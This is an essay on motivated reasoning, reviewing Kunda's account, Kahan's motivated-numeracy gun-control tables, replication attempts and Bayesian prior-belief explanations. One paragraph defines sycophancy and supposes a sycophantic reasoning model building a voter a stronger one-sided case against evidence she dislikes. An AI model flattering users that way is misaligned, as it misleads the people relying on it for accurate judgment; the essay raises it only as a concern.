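# Does better reasoning make AI-assisted moral judgment more accurate or more motivated?

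## How could being better at reasoning make a moral judgment worse?

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by a wish to reach a particular conclusion rather than to be accurate. Psychologists have looked for it in judgments about health, sport, politics and other people's characters. Someone who reasons well can use that skill to find their own mistakes, or to build a better case for what they and their friends already prefer. How the skill gets used is now also a question about language models, the text-producing AI systems behind chatbots, and about the people who consult them on moral and political matters.

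Suppose a state is about to vote on abolishing the death penalty, and a voter whose friends and party oppose executions has to decide how to vote. If executions prevent murders, that counts in their favour, though it doesn't settle the matter. She reads a study in which murder rates fell after executions resumed. She knows some statistics, so she notices that the sample is small and that the study didn't control for changes in policing. Both criticisms are fair, but she might not have looked for them if murders had risen.

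Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, describes a 1979 experiment that comes close to her situation. Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one concluding that it deterred crime and one concluding the opposite. Participants found more fault with the methods of the study that went against them, raising legitimate objections such as small samples, non-random selection and missing controls, and their views ended up further apart than they had started. The experimenters had supplied criticisms, so the result does not show that participants would have thought of the objections unaided. In fact, after reading a single study and before seeing any criticisms, participants on both sides moved towards its conclusion. Kunda's interpretation is that people accept unwelcome evidence only when they cannot refute it. Reasoning skill therefore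 matters because it affects which evidence they can refute.

### A preferred conclusion still needs a justification

Kunda distinguishes between an accuracy goal, which is wanting the right answer, whatever it turns out to be, and a directional goal, which is wanting a particular answer. Kunda counts reasoning with either goal as motivated reasoning, but the term now usually refers only to reasoning with a directional goal. A congenial conclusion is one that suits the reasoner's group, interests or self-image.

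On Kunda's account, people with a directional goal come to believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". They try to assemble a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they succeed. They search memory for supporting facts and rules, and may combine these into new theories. They don't notice that the search is lopsided, so they keep what Kunda, borrowing a phrase, calls an "illusion of objectivity".

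A small experiment by Klein and Kunda shows that motives can bias people's judgments, but only as far as the evidence plausibly allows. Participants expected to play a history trivia game either with or against a man who had answered every question correctly in a sample round. Those who expected to play against him rated his ability lower than his future partners did. They also adjusted other beliefs to fit that rating, giving luck a larger role in the game and assuming the average student was better at it. But they still rated him above average, because his perfect score left them no plausible way to rate him lower.

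Prior beliefs could instead explain many such findings, since people may doubt unwelcome evidence because they already thought the claim was unlikely. Kunda tried to rule this out by giving people an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of caffeine believed it less than women who drank little. There was no such difference among men, who presumably started with the same ideas about caffeine but had nothing at stake, or among women when the article described the risks as mild. This is decent evidence for a motive in this one case, but few of the studies Kunda reviews were designed to separate the two explanations.

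Reasoning skill can help people reach an accurate conclusion or the conclusion they want. Kunda points out that wanting to be right reduces bias only in people who have a better method available, recognise it as better and can call it up when they need it. A good reasoner has more such methods, but can also use them to serve a directional goal. Ginossar and Trope gave people a problem in which a witness to a hit-and-run accident says that the car was green. People usually go by the witness's reliability and ignore the proportion of cars that are green, although a sound estimate needs both. Participants told to answer as the lawyer for the green-car company did take that proportion into account. Kunda concedes that playing a lawyer may simply have made them think harder, but the statistical rule was available to them all along.

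Kunda also suspected that wanting to be accurate could make judgment worse when a person already wants to reach a particular conclusion. Someone who would face serious consequences for being wrong about a cherished belief may work harder to justify it. Nobody had seriously tested this in 1990, and it is a claim about effort, so extending it to reasoning ability takes a further step.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, describe a newspaper seller who mistakenly gives Dana a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. To justify keeping it, she tells herself that he is a fool, that he has sold her wet papers before, and that almost everyone keeps such money. If she had watched a stranger pocket it, she would have thought it plainly wrong. Dana is rationalizing, which means giving reasons for a judgment that those reasons did not produce. Schwitzgebel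 and Ellis suggest two signs of this. If she lost one of her reasons, she would find another or stop giving reasons, without changing her mind. And if she no longer wanted to keep the money, her reasons would no longer satisfy her. They treat these as symptoms rather than a definition, since a determined rationalizer sometimes runs out of excuses and sometimes finds a sound argument.

If Dana were clever, she would spot weak arguments more easily, which ought to protect her. But she would also think of more arguments for keeping the money, and Schwitzgebel and Ellis suspect that this may cancel or outweigh the protection. They add that a preference can influence moral reasoning at many points, such as which facts come to mind, which experts seem trustworthy, and which objections look serious. A person who is only slightly biased at each point can reach a very different conclusion from an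 impartial reasoner.

Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, use incentives to explain why people skilled enough to reason accurately would still lean toward their group's view. One citizen's opinion on climate change affects neither the climate nor the law, but if it offends her friends and colleagues, she can lose their trust and perhaps her livelihood. The researchers call the result identity-protective cognition, which is motivated reasoning whose goal is to keep one's standing in a valued group. They expect it only on the few factual questions that have come to signal group membership, unlike the question of whether antibiotics work, which does not divide Americans by party.

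Kahan and colleagues add that careful thought is tiring, so people save it for when it benefits them. When the obvious answer to a problem is wrong but suits a skilled reasoner's group, she has no reason to look further and gets it wrong along with everybody else. If the obvious answer threatens her group, she checks it, and her skill leads her to the correct answer, which is also the one her group welcomes. A less skilled person may be just as keen to check but fail to find the correct answer. The skill they studied was numeracy, the ability and readiness to reason correctly with numbers, which researchers measure with a short test.

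A language model's chain of thought is the written reasoning it produces before its answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a reasoning system as one that generates such intermediate steps before its final output. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the user's views or actions regardless of merit. The report describes it as flattering or validating users even when that means giving them inaccurate or harmful information. A sycophantic model that reasons well could write the voter a much better case against the study she dislikes than she could write herself. Researchers can measure whether a model's answers favour one side without settling whether the model wants anything.

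### Which parts of a moral judgment have an answer key

The voter's judgment contains at least two kinds of claim. Whether executions deter murder is a factual question. It may be hard to answer, but it has a right answer, and an experimenter who asks what a particular table of data supports can mark the responses as correct or incorrect. Whether the state may kill a murderer is a moral question with no agreed answer, and what "correct" could mean there is a philosophical problem. As Kahan and colleagues note, judgments of value remain after the basic facts are known.

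In *Motivated political reasoning*, Barron, Becker and Huck (2021) distinguish factual statements from moral ones by the questions they ask about them. They asked people how likely a factual statement such as "Animals feel less pain than humans" was to be true, and how much they agreed with a moral statement such as "It is wrong to eat animals." Facts can properly inform values here, since someone who comes to believe that animals suffer much as people do has a reason to want the killing to stop. But values are not evidence for facts, so wishing that everyone were vegetarian should not change what someone believes a cow feels.

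The psychologist Peter Ditto told Murdock, a writer for the University of California's newsroom, that people who think the death penalty is wrong also think it fails to deter crime. But someone who believes the state must never kill could accept that executions save lives and still oppose them. According to Pacific Standard's *Red ‘Facts,’ Blue ‘Facts’*, Ditto and Brittany Liu asked 1,567 visitors to a research website about four moral issues, including capital punishment. Across their experiments, people's views on whether an act was wrong in itself were closely related to their beliefs about its consequences. In *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, Liu, Wojcik and Ditto argue that people shape their factual beliefs to fit their moral intuitions.

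A correlation can't show that moral values shape factual beliefs, because someone whose verdict rests on a belief about deterrence would show the same pattern for good reasons. Barron and colleagues therefore tested the direction of influence in an experiment with a nationally representative sample of 1,500 US adults, covering six contested subjects, including migration, abortion and animal welfare. One group reported its factual beliefs straight away. The other first answered the matching moral questions, which brought their values to mind. Overall, the two groups held almost identical factual beliefs. But when Barron and colleagues split the groups by politics, as planned, people on both the left and the right who had answered the moral questions first reported factual beliefs closer to their own party's average. The shift was nearly as large as the gap between left and right in the group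 that had not seen the moral questions. This shows that the factual beliefs people bring to a moral judgment can shift without new information, but it isn't clean evidence that values alone moved them, because the moral questions may have worked partly by reminding people which side they were on.

Only the factual inputs to a moral judgment can be marked right or wrong, so experimenters can measure slant in them as the difference in accuracy between congenial and uncongenial versions of the same problem. Moral verdicts can be slanted too. In a swap test, the experimenter changes only who benefits or which group the question names, and checks whether the verdict changes. But a verdict that stays the same may be mistaken in both versions, so the test can't show whether it is correct.

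### Three things skill could do to the slant

For questions that can be marked, one equation covers the possibilities:

P(correct) = b0 + b1·R + b2·C + b3·R·C

P(correct) is the chance of a right answer. R is reasoning ability, set at 0 for a weak reasoner and 1 for a strong one. C is 1 when the correct answer is congenial and 0 when it is uncongenial. b0 is the weak reasoner's accuracy on uncongenial problems, b1 is the amount that ability adds on those problems, and b2 is the weak reasoner's slant. The slant at any level of ability is b2 + b3·R, so b3 measures how the slant changes with ability. If b2 is positive, the slant widens with ability when b3 is positive, narrows when b3 is negative, and stays the same when b3 is zero.

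Besides a person's test score, R could stand for a language model's capability or for whether someone has an AI system helping with the reasoning.

The figures in this table are invented. The averages assume equal numbers of congenial and uncongenial problems.

| | Congenial | Uncongenial | Slant (points) | Average | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak reasoners | 50% | 40% | 10 | 45% | |
| Strong reasoners, if skill widens the slant | 80% | 45% | 35 | 62.5% | +0.25 |
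| Strong reasoners, if the slant stays constant | 70% | 60% | 10 | 65% | 0 |
| Strong reasoners, if skill narrows the slant | 80% | 78% | 2 | 79% | −0.08 |

Results from real data are mixed. Kahan and colleagues reported a widening slant among people reading figures on gun control. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) fitted a linear equation of this form to answers from 2,355 US adults and found a constant slant of about nine points.

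In the widening case, strong reasoners do better than weak ones on both kinds of problem, and average accuracy rises from 45% to 62.5%. But their slant, the degree to which their answers depend on what suits them, more than triples. A researcher who reported only average accuracy would miss this, since 62.5% is close to the 65% in the constant case. Strong reasoners from opposing parties also disagree more. When two of them see the same data, their chances of reading it correctly differ by 35 points, compared with 10 points for two weak reasoners.

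Suppose the voter's verdict rests on 40 two-answer factual questions, and the truth favours her side on 20 and the other side on 20. As a weak reasoner, she gets 10 of the first group and 8 of the second right. Her 12 mistakes in the second group also leave her with beliefs that favour her side, so she holds 22 such beliefs in total. As a strong reasoner in the widening case, she gets 16 and 9 right, which raises her correct answers from 18 to 25. But her beliefs now favour her side on 27 questions, when accurate beliefs would favour it on only 20. If her verdict follows the balance of her beliefs, better reasoning has moved it further from where the facts would put it.

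## Do more numerate people read evidence more selectively?

Better reasoning leaves the voter further from the facts only if her slant increases with her skill. The best-known evidence that this happens is a gun-control experiment by Kahan and colleagues, conducted with 1,111 US adults in spring 2013 and published in 2017. They gave each participant a nine-question numeracy test, combined party and ideology into a single political scale, and asked what a small table of results showed.

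### One table in four versions

Some participants read that medical researchers had tried a new cream on people with rashes and left another group of patients untreated. In one version the results were these:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 74.8% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 83.6% |

Participants saw only the four counts, without the percentages. They had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or more likely to get worse than those who didn't. Because the groups differ in size, the answer depends on proportions. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), who reused the same numbers in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, explain that 223 of the 298 patients who used the cream got better, compared with 107 of the 128 who didn't use it, so the recovery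 rate was almost nine percentage points lower among cream users.

Most people don't compare proportions. Some look only at the top row, where 223 patients improved and 75 got worse, and conclude that the cream works. But rashes often clear up on their own, and only the untreated group can show how often. Others look only at the first column, where 223 patients improved with the cream and 107 improved without it. But more than twice as many patients used the cream, so more of them would have improved even if it did nothing. Kahan and colleagues picked the numbers so that both shortcuts give the wrong answer.

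In another version, they swapped the column headings, so that the 223 were patients whose rash had got worse. In this version, 25.2% of cream users had improved, compared with 16.4% of non-users, so the right answer was that the cream helped. Both shortcuts suggest that it did harm.

The remaining two versions used the same four numbers for a political question. The rows separated cities that had banned private citizens from carrying concealed handguns in public from cities that had not, and the columns counted how many saw crime go up or down. In one version, cities with a ban were more likely than the others to see crime fall. In the other, the headings were changed so that cities with a ban were more likely to see it rise. Kahan and colleagues expected the first result to suit liberal Democrats and the second conservative Republicans. Each participant saw only one of the four versions.

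A table like this can't prove that a cream or a law caused anything. One reader, commenting on Andrew Gelman's blog post *Dan Kahan tells this story* (2018), said that if asked for proof they would answer "no" whatever the numbers, because the problem doesn't explain who judged the rashes or whether the judges knew which patients had used the cream. The gap between the two groups is also only just significant by a standard test (P = 0.047). The "correct" answer is therefore only the better supported of the two options. Still, these doubts apply equally to the cream and the handgun ban, so a participant who raised them only about a table whose result they disliked would be reasoning selectively.

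### Where numeracy helped

Overall, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer. This is more than the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that many of them took a shortcut.

More numerate people did better on the skin cream problem, but only the most numerate did well. In the top half of numeracy scores, 48% got the right answer. At or above the 90th percentile, where people had answered at least seven of the nine numeracy questions correctly, 75% did. Democrats and Republicans did equally well on this problem. On the gun control problem, only 57% of people with equally high scores were right, and whether they were right depended heavily on which result they had seen.

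The next table shows this for people who got three answers right on the numeracy test and people who got seven right. The figures are calculated from the regression coefficients in Kahan and colleagues' working paper. They are averaged over both gun tables and over a Democrat and a Republican, each one standard deviation from the political average.

| Gun-control tables | Congenial | Uncongenial | Slant (points) |
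|---|---|---|---|
| Low numeracy (three correct) | 52% | 27% | 25 |
| High numeracy (seven correct) | 79% | 33% | 46 |

The more numerate group is 27 percentage points more likely than the less numerate group to read a table correctly when the result fits their politics, but only 6 points more likely when it doesn't. The contrast is starkest for conservative Republicans shown a table in which the ban had reduced crime. The equation gives the highly numerate among them about a 20% chance of reading it correctly, and the less numerate 19%.

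Kahan and colleagues ran their own simulations from the same equation, which put the slant at 25 points for low numeracy and 45 for high numeracy. The difference of 20 points has a margin of error of 16, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 36. The regression term that tests for this difference is 2.17 standard errors from zero, a P value of about 0.03. Very few people scored high enough to show the effect at its strongest. If a tenth of the sample got seven or more questions right and half of those saw a gun table, about 55 people were divided among two parties and two versions. The experiment gives much stronger evidence that people read the tables with a slant than that the slant grew with numeracy.

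### Why a slanted reading might be rational

The experiment tested two competing explanations of public disagreement. The science comprehension thesis, as Kahan and colleagues call it, holds that people stay divided over questions such as gun control because they reason badly about evidence, so more numerate people should interpret evidence with less bias. Kahan and colleagues' own identity-protective account predicts more bias among numerate people, because they check only the unwelcome answers.

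They also considered whether participants had simply given their side's answer without looking at the numbers, but at least some of the numerate participants must have worked the answer out. Less numerate people did far worse than they did on congenial tables. If everyone had just given their side's answer, the two groups would have done equally well, since knowing what one's party thinks about guns takes no arithmetic.

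Kahan and colleagues argue that such selectivity can be rational for an individual, because being wrong about handgun bans harms her less than falling out with her friends would. They call this "expressive rationality", meaning that the belief shows whose side she is on. If everyone reasons this way, the country can't agree on facts it needs to protect itself, and no one can fix that by changing her own mind. They conclude that the best reasoners can be expected to be the most biased, and that better teaching of science and critical thinking won't end these disputes. They would instead try to stop answers to factual questions from becoming signs of group membership. In a footnote, they allow that some people may have a habit of mind that protects them from this bias, but they think it is rare and different from numeracy.

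The argument shows how a slanted belief could benefit the person who holds it, but not that participants slanted their answers for that reason. Their friends weren't watching them take the online survey, so the incentive would have had to work through habit, and Kahan and colleagues did not vary what participants stood to lose. The experiment also can't distinguish someone who misread an unwelcome table from someone who half understood it and, being unsure, leaned towards the answer she liked. Another commenter on Andrew Gelman's blog made this point, noting that such a lean would change a person's score without changing how well she understood the numbers. Numerate people might also have relied more on their existing beliefs about gun laws, whatever their group thought.

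### Small samples and few conservatives

Ballarini and Sloman (2017) ran the first outside test, reported in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, and it soon led to a dispute. They gave students a series of problems modelled on Kahan's and found a general slant, but no sign that it grew with numeracy. Their abstract says they "failed to replicate" the effect.

Brandt (2017), in *Key Insight*, a post on the website of Kahan's research project, explains why Ballarini and Sloman's study proved little. It started with 66 students, of whom only about one (1%) was conservative. Testing whether numerate conservatives read tables differently from less numerate ones requires a fair number of both. Sloman argued that the study made up for its small sample by having each student solve several problems. Brandt replies that extra problems help to show how the same people respond to different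 tables, but reveal little about how numerate people differ from less numerate ones.

In emails that Kahan passed to Gelman, the two sides argued about different points. Sloman conceded that he and Ballarini "could have had a bigger N and more conservatives", but he stood by the report, writing that they had expected to find Kahan's pattern and had found the opposite. Kahan objected to the word "replicate" because readers who saw only the abstract would count the study as a failed replication. Gelman sided with Kahan.

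Kahan then wrote a formal reply with Ellen Peters, another of the original researchers. According to the abstract in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Browse Papers*, they objected mainly that the student study lacked statistical power, meaning it had a poor chance of detecting the effect if it existed, and they reported a successful replication of their own. Connor and colleagues say this replication had 1,596 participants and that one by a different laboratory would be more persuasive.

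Kahan and Peters were right about the student study, but their objection also applies to their own evidence. A widening that is barely detectable among 1,111 people needs to be confirmed in a larger sample. One of Gelman's readers made a similar complaint, judging the effect to be probably small and variable.

### A larger test on five topics

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, designed their experiment to address this objection. In January 2022 they recruited 2,355 people from AmeriSpeak, a panel whose organisers choose members at random to represent the US population. They registered their plan in advance and consulted one of the original researchers, who agreed that the panel was representative enough.

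Stagnaro and colleagues assigned each participant one of five topics, chosen because pretesting showed that they sharply divided Democrats from Republicans: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. Participants stated their position on the topic, took a nine-question numeracy test, and then read a table comparing cities that had and had not adopted a policy. The researchers used the same four numbers as Kahan and randomized which answer the numbers supported.

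Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their politics (95% confidence interval 5.2 to 13.5). More numerate participants were also more likely to be right, by almost the same amount whether the correct answer suited their politics (numeracy coefficient 0.111) or not (0.110). The interaction, b3 in the equation for the slant, was 0.002 (P = 0.94).

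The high P value is unlikely to mean only that the study was too small to detect a difference, because the confidence interval extends no further than about 0.04 on either side of zero. If the coefficients are per standard deviation of numeracy, as their size suggests, 0.04 is four points per standard deviation. Kahan's 20-point widening comes to about ten, because three and seven correct answers are roughly two standard deviations apart. Stagnaro and colleagues could have missed a slight widening, but probably not one as large as Kahan's best estimate.

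On gun control alone, the pattern was the opposite. Participants below the median in numeracy showed a slant of 19.2 points (P = 0.001), while those above it showed a slant of 1.9 points, which was not significantly different from zero (P = 0.806). A significant slant in only one half of the group doesn't establish that the halves differ, and a direct test of the difference was not significant (P = 0.089), so these results don't show that numeracy removes the slant on guns. Taxation was the only topic that leaned in Kahan's direction, and that result was not significant either (P = 0.069). With five topics, a couple of stray results in opposite directions are not surprising.

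This answers Kahan and Peters's complaint about unrepresentative samples and, because there were twice as many participants as in the original, largely answers the one about sample size. The answer is weaker for gun control itself, because only about a fifth of the participants, some 470 people, saw that topic, whereas about 550 had seen a gun table in 2013. The question had also changed, from whether a ban on concealed handguns affected crime to whether gun control affected gun deaths. The widening could therefore still be real for one particular law in one particular year. But Kahan's theory covers any factual question that has come to signal which side a person is on, and the widening did not appear across five such questions taken together.

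### The rest of the replication record

Stagnaro and colleagues count one success, six failures and three mixed results among ten earlier attempts by other teams. Three years before, Connor and colleagues counted four successes, including Kahan and Peters's own, and mentioned the student study only in a footnote.

The later failures account for part of the difference, but the two teams also seem to define success differently. Connor and colleagues report that they reproduced "the motivated numeracy effect", by which they mean the slant itself, though they found no greater polarization among highly numerate people. Stagnaro and colleagues mean the growth of the slant with numeracy, so they list the same experiment as a failure. Stagnaro's list also omits two of the four studies that Connor and colleagues count as successes: Washburn and Skitka's study of 1,347 people, which covered gun control,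 health care reform, nuclear power and same-sex marriage, and three gun-control experiments by Khanna and Sood. Connor and colleagues say that Washburn and Skitka found the effect among both liberals and conservatives, but this alone doesn't establish that it grew with numeracy.

The one success on Stagnaro's list is a study by Nurse and Grant, who gave 504 Australians a table about climate change and found that the slant was greater among the more numerate. In Sweden, Lind and colleagues asked about refugees and crime and found that people's answers followed their outlook, but numeracy seemed to reduce the slant.

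Connor and colleagues recruited 746 people online, mostly British, and gave them a table about whether stricter entry rules made recent immigrants more or less radical. Political outlook affected who read the table correctly, but the study found no significant evidence that this effect was larger among more numerate people (P = 0.72 on one measure of politics and 0.87 on the other). This null result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had planned for 1,600 participants but ran out of money. The average participant also got more than five of the seven numeracy questions right, which left little room to tell good reasoners from very good ones. And everyone had first spent about ten minutes researching the subject online, which could have changed how they read the table.

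Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, tested 1,500 Americans just before the 2020 presidential election, using tables about masks, lockdowns, vaccine side effects and the drug hydroxychloroquine. They predicted a partisan slant in how people read the tables but found none, so there was no slant for numeracy to increase. Democrats and Republicans scored about the same on every table. Opinion on vaccines was still shifting, so the researchers may have guessed wrongly which results would please which party, but a wrong guess would still have left the two parties with different scores. Maguire and colleagues suggest that people of both parties relied on what they already believed about the disease.

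Reviewers disagree about the result of *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021). Stagnaro and colleagues call it mixed. Maguire and colleagues, a team that includes Persson, say the replication failed to find evidence for the pattern. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) also lists it among the null results, but describes the science as "hardly settled".

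| Study | Sample | Topic | Slant? | Wider among the numerate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | 1,111 US adults | Gun control | Yes | Yes |
| Kahan and Peters | 1,596 people | Gun control | Yes | Yes |
| Ballarini and Sloman | 66 students | Politicized data | Yes | No |
| Nurse and Grant | 504 Australians | Climate change | Yes | Yes |
| Lind and colleagues | Swedish sample | Refugees and crime | Yes | No, narrower |
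| Connor and colleagues | 746, mostly British | Immigration | Yes | No |
| Maguire and colleagues | 1,500 US adults | COVID-19 | No | No |
| Stagnaro and colleagues | 2,355 US adults | Five topics | Yes | No |

Counting the studies on each side would be a poor way to settle the question. Two of the three positive results come from Kahan's group. On the other side, four of the ten attempts on Stagnaro's list share two authors, Västfjäll and Tinghög, so they are less independent than they appear. The studies also differ in country, topic and how they measured politics, and several were too small to detect a modest interaction. The experiment in *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (2024) was also inconclusive. Participants favoured results that matched their attitudes, and numeracy did not significantly change how strongly they did so, but a further analysis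 could neither confirm nor rule out an effect of numeracy. The 2023 experiment deserves the most weight because it had the largest sample in the table, a plan made in advance, and a panel that one of the original researchers had approved.

### Why educated people disagree more in surveys

Opinion surveys also support the idea that people with stronger reasoning skills read evidence more selectively. In 2012 Kahan and a larger team reported that the Americans who understood science best were the most divided over climate change and nuclear power. In 2017 Drummond and Fischhoff found that better-educated people were also more divided on several disputed scientific subjects, including climate change and stem cell research. Kahan and colleagues treat such surveys as evidence that able people use their reasoning selectively.

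The surveys count against the simplest version of the science comprehension thesis, on which education would bring everyone closer together. But they can't show how educated people came to disagree. Someone with a degree is likely to follow politics more closely and to know better what her party thinks about nuclear power. She may also read more, and read different things from a graduate in the other party. Maguire and colleagues cite a finding by Pennycook and others that Americans' doubts about COVID-19 were closely tied to which news outlets they preferred. Two people could each draw sensible conclusions from what they had read and still disagree sharply.

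Giving everyone the same table removes that difference, so the table experiments test selective reasoning better than the surveys do. But experimenters can't assign numeracy at random, and numerate people may have started with different beliefs. The experiments do show that the survey pattern could arise even if bias didn't grow with skill. Educated people probably come across more studies and statistics than others. If they read each one with the same modest bias as everyone else, they would still accumulate more biased readings over the years, and those on opposite sides could drift further apart.

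### A constant slant

Of the three possibilities, the evidence best fits a slant that stays roughly constant while accuracy rises. The evidence for widening is mainly an imprecise estimate that a larger experiment did not reproduce. The evidence for narrowing comes from the Swedish study and one-fifth of the 2023 sample, and neither is strong enough to support a general conclusion. The slant may well widen on some questions and narrow on others, and every study so far could have missed an effect of a few points in either direction.

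A constant bias is better for the voter than one that grows with her reasoning skill, but it still doesn't make her impartial. Suppose better reasoning raises her accuracy from 50% to 70% on the 20 questions where the truth favours her side, and from 40% to 60% on the 20 where it favours the other. She now gets 26 right instead of 18. But 22 of her 40 beliefs still favour her side, though 14 of those are now correct and 8 mistaken, compared with 10 and 12 before. If she votes on the balance of her beliefs, she is better informed but her verdict is as biased as it was.

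## Is selective reasoning a bias or a sensible use of prior beliefs?

The voter's slant might come from her prior beliefs rather than from what she wants. She may distrust a study finding that executions deter murder because she has read several that found they don't. A prior belief is how likely a person thought a claim was before seeing the new evidence, and good reasoners take theirs into account. For example, someone whose bathroom scale shows that she lost ten kilos overnight has good reason to doubt the reading and weigh herself again.

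Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the two standard experimental designs often can't separate the effects of what people want to be true from the effects of what they already believe. In one, researchers describe identical methods as reaching a welcome conclusion for some participants and an unwelcome one for others, as Kahan and colleagues did with their gun tables. In the other, they attribute identical information to one party or the other. Researchers intend these changes to affect only how welcome the conclusion is, but Democrats and Republicans start with different beliefs about the world, so the changes also affect how surprising it is.

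A 2013 experiment by Kahan, which Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) discuss in *Bayesian or biased?*, shows why it is hard to tell bias from a sensible use of prior beliefs. Participants took a short reasoning test that Kahan described as a measure of open-minded, reflective thinking. He told some of them that people who accept climate change score higher on it, and others that sceptics do. People on the left and right each rated the test as more valid when told that their own side scored higher, and this divide was largest among the best scorers. They could have been using their reasoning skills to flatter their own side, but someone who already considers climate sceptics closed-minded also has a reason to doubt a test of open-mindedness on which sceptics do well. A review of climate opinion research, *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, concludes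 that the findings are equally consistent with people wanting the truth but disagreeing about which evidence is credible.

### When it makes sense to check only the unwelcome answer

Suppose a reader's first glance at a table is right 60% of the time, and before looking she gives 80% odds that the table shows a policy works. Out of 100 such tables, she expects 80 to show that it works. She reads 48 of those correctly and mistakes 32 for failures. Of the 20 that show failure, she reads 12 correctly and mistakes 8 for successes. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining a prior belief with new evidence:

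P(table shows "works" | she reads "works") = 48 / (48 + 8) ≈ 0.86

P(table shows "fails" | she reads "fails") = 12 / (12 + 32) ≈ 0.27

She therefore has far more reason to recheck a reading of "fails" than a reading of "works", even if she doesn't care which is true. How much rechecking helps depends on her skill. The next table shows how reporting the second reading instead of the first changes the chance of being right for two readers. The skilled reader's second, careful reading is right 90% of the time, while the less skilled reader's second reading is no better than her first.

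| First reading | Skilled reader | Less skilled reader |
|---|---|---|
| "Works" (86% likely to be right) | +4 points | −26 points |
| "Fails" (27% likely to be right) | +63 points | +33 points |

Both readers gain from rechecking the surprising answer, and the skilled reader gains more. The less skilled reader should not recheck a reading of "works". The skilled reader would do slightly better, by four points, if she rechecked it too, but careful checking takes effort, and she may decide that the gain isn't worth it.

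Kahan and colleagues chose their numbers to mislead at first glance. Suppose two readers, one more skilled than the other, both expect success, are misled every time, and recheck only surprising answers. A table showing success looks like failure at first, so both recheck it, and the skilled reader is right 90% of the time and the other 60%. A table showing failure looks like success, so neither rechecks it and both are wrong. The accuracy gap between the two kinds of table is therefore 90 points for the skilled reader and 60 for the other. This slant grows with skill even though neither reader prefers either answer.

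This result depends on people reporting what they last read. If the less skilled reader instead ignored the table and always answered "works", she would by her own estimate be right 80% of the time, compared with 74% if she rechecked selectively. Her slant would then be 100 points, and greater skill would narrow it. Prior beliefs can therefore produce a slant that either widens or narrows with skill, depending on how people choose their answers.

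### What prior beliefs can't excuse

Participants were asked what a table showed, and the correct answer depended only on its numbers, not on anyone's view of handgun bans. A reader can use a prior belief to decide when to recheck her arithmetic, but once she has done it carefully, the belief has no further bearing on the answer. The researchers also assigned the versions at random, so the two results were equally likely. Her first reading is then 60% likely to be right whichever result it gives, and she has no more reason to recheck one result than the other. Someone who believed the table reported a real study couldn't have known the odds were even, so her expectation was reasonable but wrong.

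The 80% may come from wishful thinking. Suppose she began at even odds and read four equally good studies, two on each side, each of which should have doubled or halved the odds. An impartial reader would end at even odds. If she accepted the two she liked and dismissed the others, her odds rose to four to one, or 80%. She can apply Bayes' rule perfectly from then on and still bring that bias into every new judgment.

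*Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* describes a related reply from Kahan. In his view, a person's wish to agree with her group can cause both her prior belief and her treatment of new evidence, so the two can be correlated without the belief affecting how she treats the evidence. But a sincere prior belief would produce the same pattern, a problem Ditto and colleagues call an "empirical catch-22".

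### Wanting to calculate

*Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* raises a different objection that would hold even if the widening slant were real. Kahan defines motivated reasoning as giving evidence more or less weight according to whether it suits one's group. But in his explanation of the gun tables, numerate people who see a threatening result correctly do the same calculation they would do for the skin cream. Their wish to reject the result prompts them to reason without distorting how they do it.

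Kahan's account also doesn't explain why numerate people didn't check a gun table that seemed to favour their side. The absence of a threat can't be the reason, because they often checked the skin cream table, where nothing threatened them either. Perhaps they were afraid of what they would find. The paper counts this fear as a motive for not reasoning, which is closer to avoiding information than to misreading it.

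How much this objection matters depends partly on how motivated reasoning is defined. If it includes any reasoning steered by such a wish, then people can steer their reasoning by choosing when to stop checking, and a fair-minded person who stopped there could be blamed for missing evidence she could easily have found. The objection weakens Kahan's inference more. People can check selectively because of a wish, because of a prior belief, or because they are better informed and so have firmer beliefs and more reason to distrust a surprising source. A slant that grew with numeracy wouldn't show which of these caused it.

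### Sixteen political statements

In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring what people believed beforehand and calculating what they ought to believe afterwards. In their first study, 501 US adults rated 16 political statements from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Half the statements would favour Democrats if true and half would favour Republicans, and half of each set were true. After each rating, participants saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew was right two times in three. They later rated all the statements again without being reminded of their first ratings or the signals. Someone who starts at 60% and sees TRUE should move to 75%, so a move to 80% overshoots by five points.

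Participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, seven questions with tempting wrong answers. Those who scored higher were closer to the calculated belief (a rank correlation of −0.20 between score and error). In a second study, 1,004 people judged how reliable the signals were, and the researchers used their judgments in the calculation. The correlation was −0.18. Both correlations were much weaker when the researchers measured error as a ratio (−0.06 and −0.07), and the −0.06 was not statistically significant. The link disappeared when they repeated the first study with the signals hidden, so high scorers hadn't simply given steadier ratings.

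In both studies, higher scorers responded relatively more to signals that favoured their party, and the interaction was significant. In the first study, this is weaker support for Kahan than it first appears, because low scorers had moved too far on unwelcome signals and not far enough on welcome ones, while high scorers were near the right belief on both. In the equation for the slant, b2 was negative and b3 was positive, so skill brought the slant up towards zero. Tappin and colleagues suspect that the low scorers' reversed slant was mostly noise. People tended to rate welcome statements as likely from the start, so a careless second rating had more room to fall than to rise.

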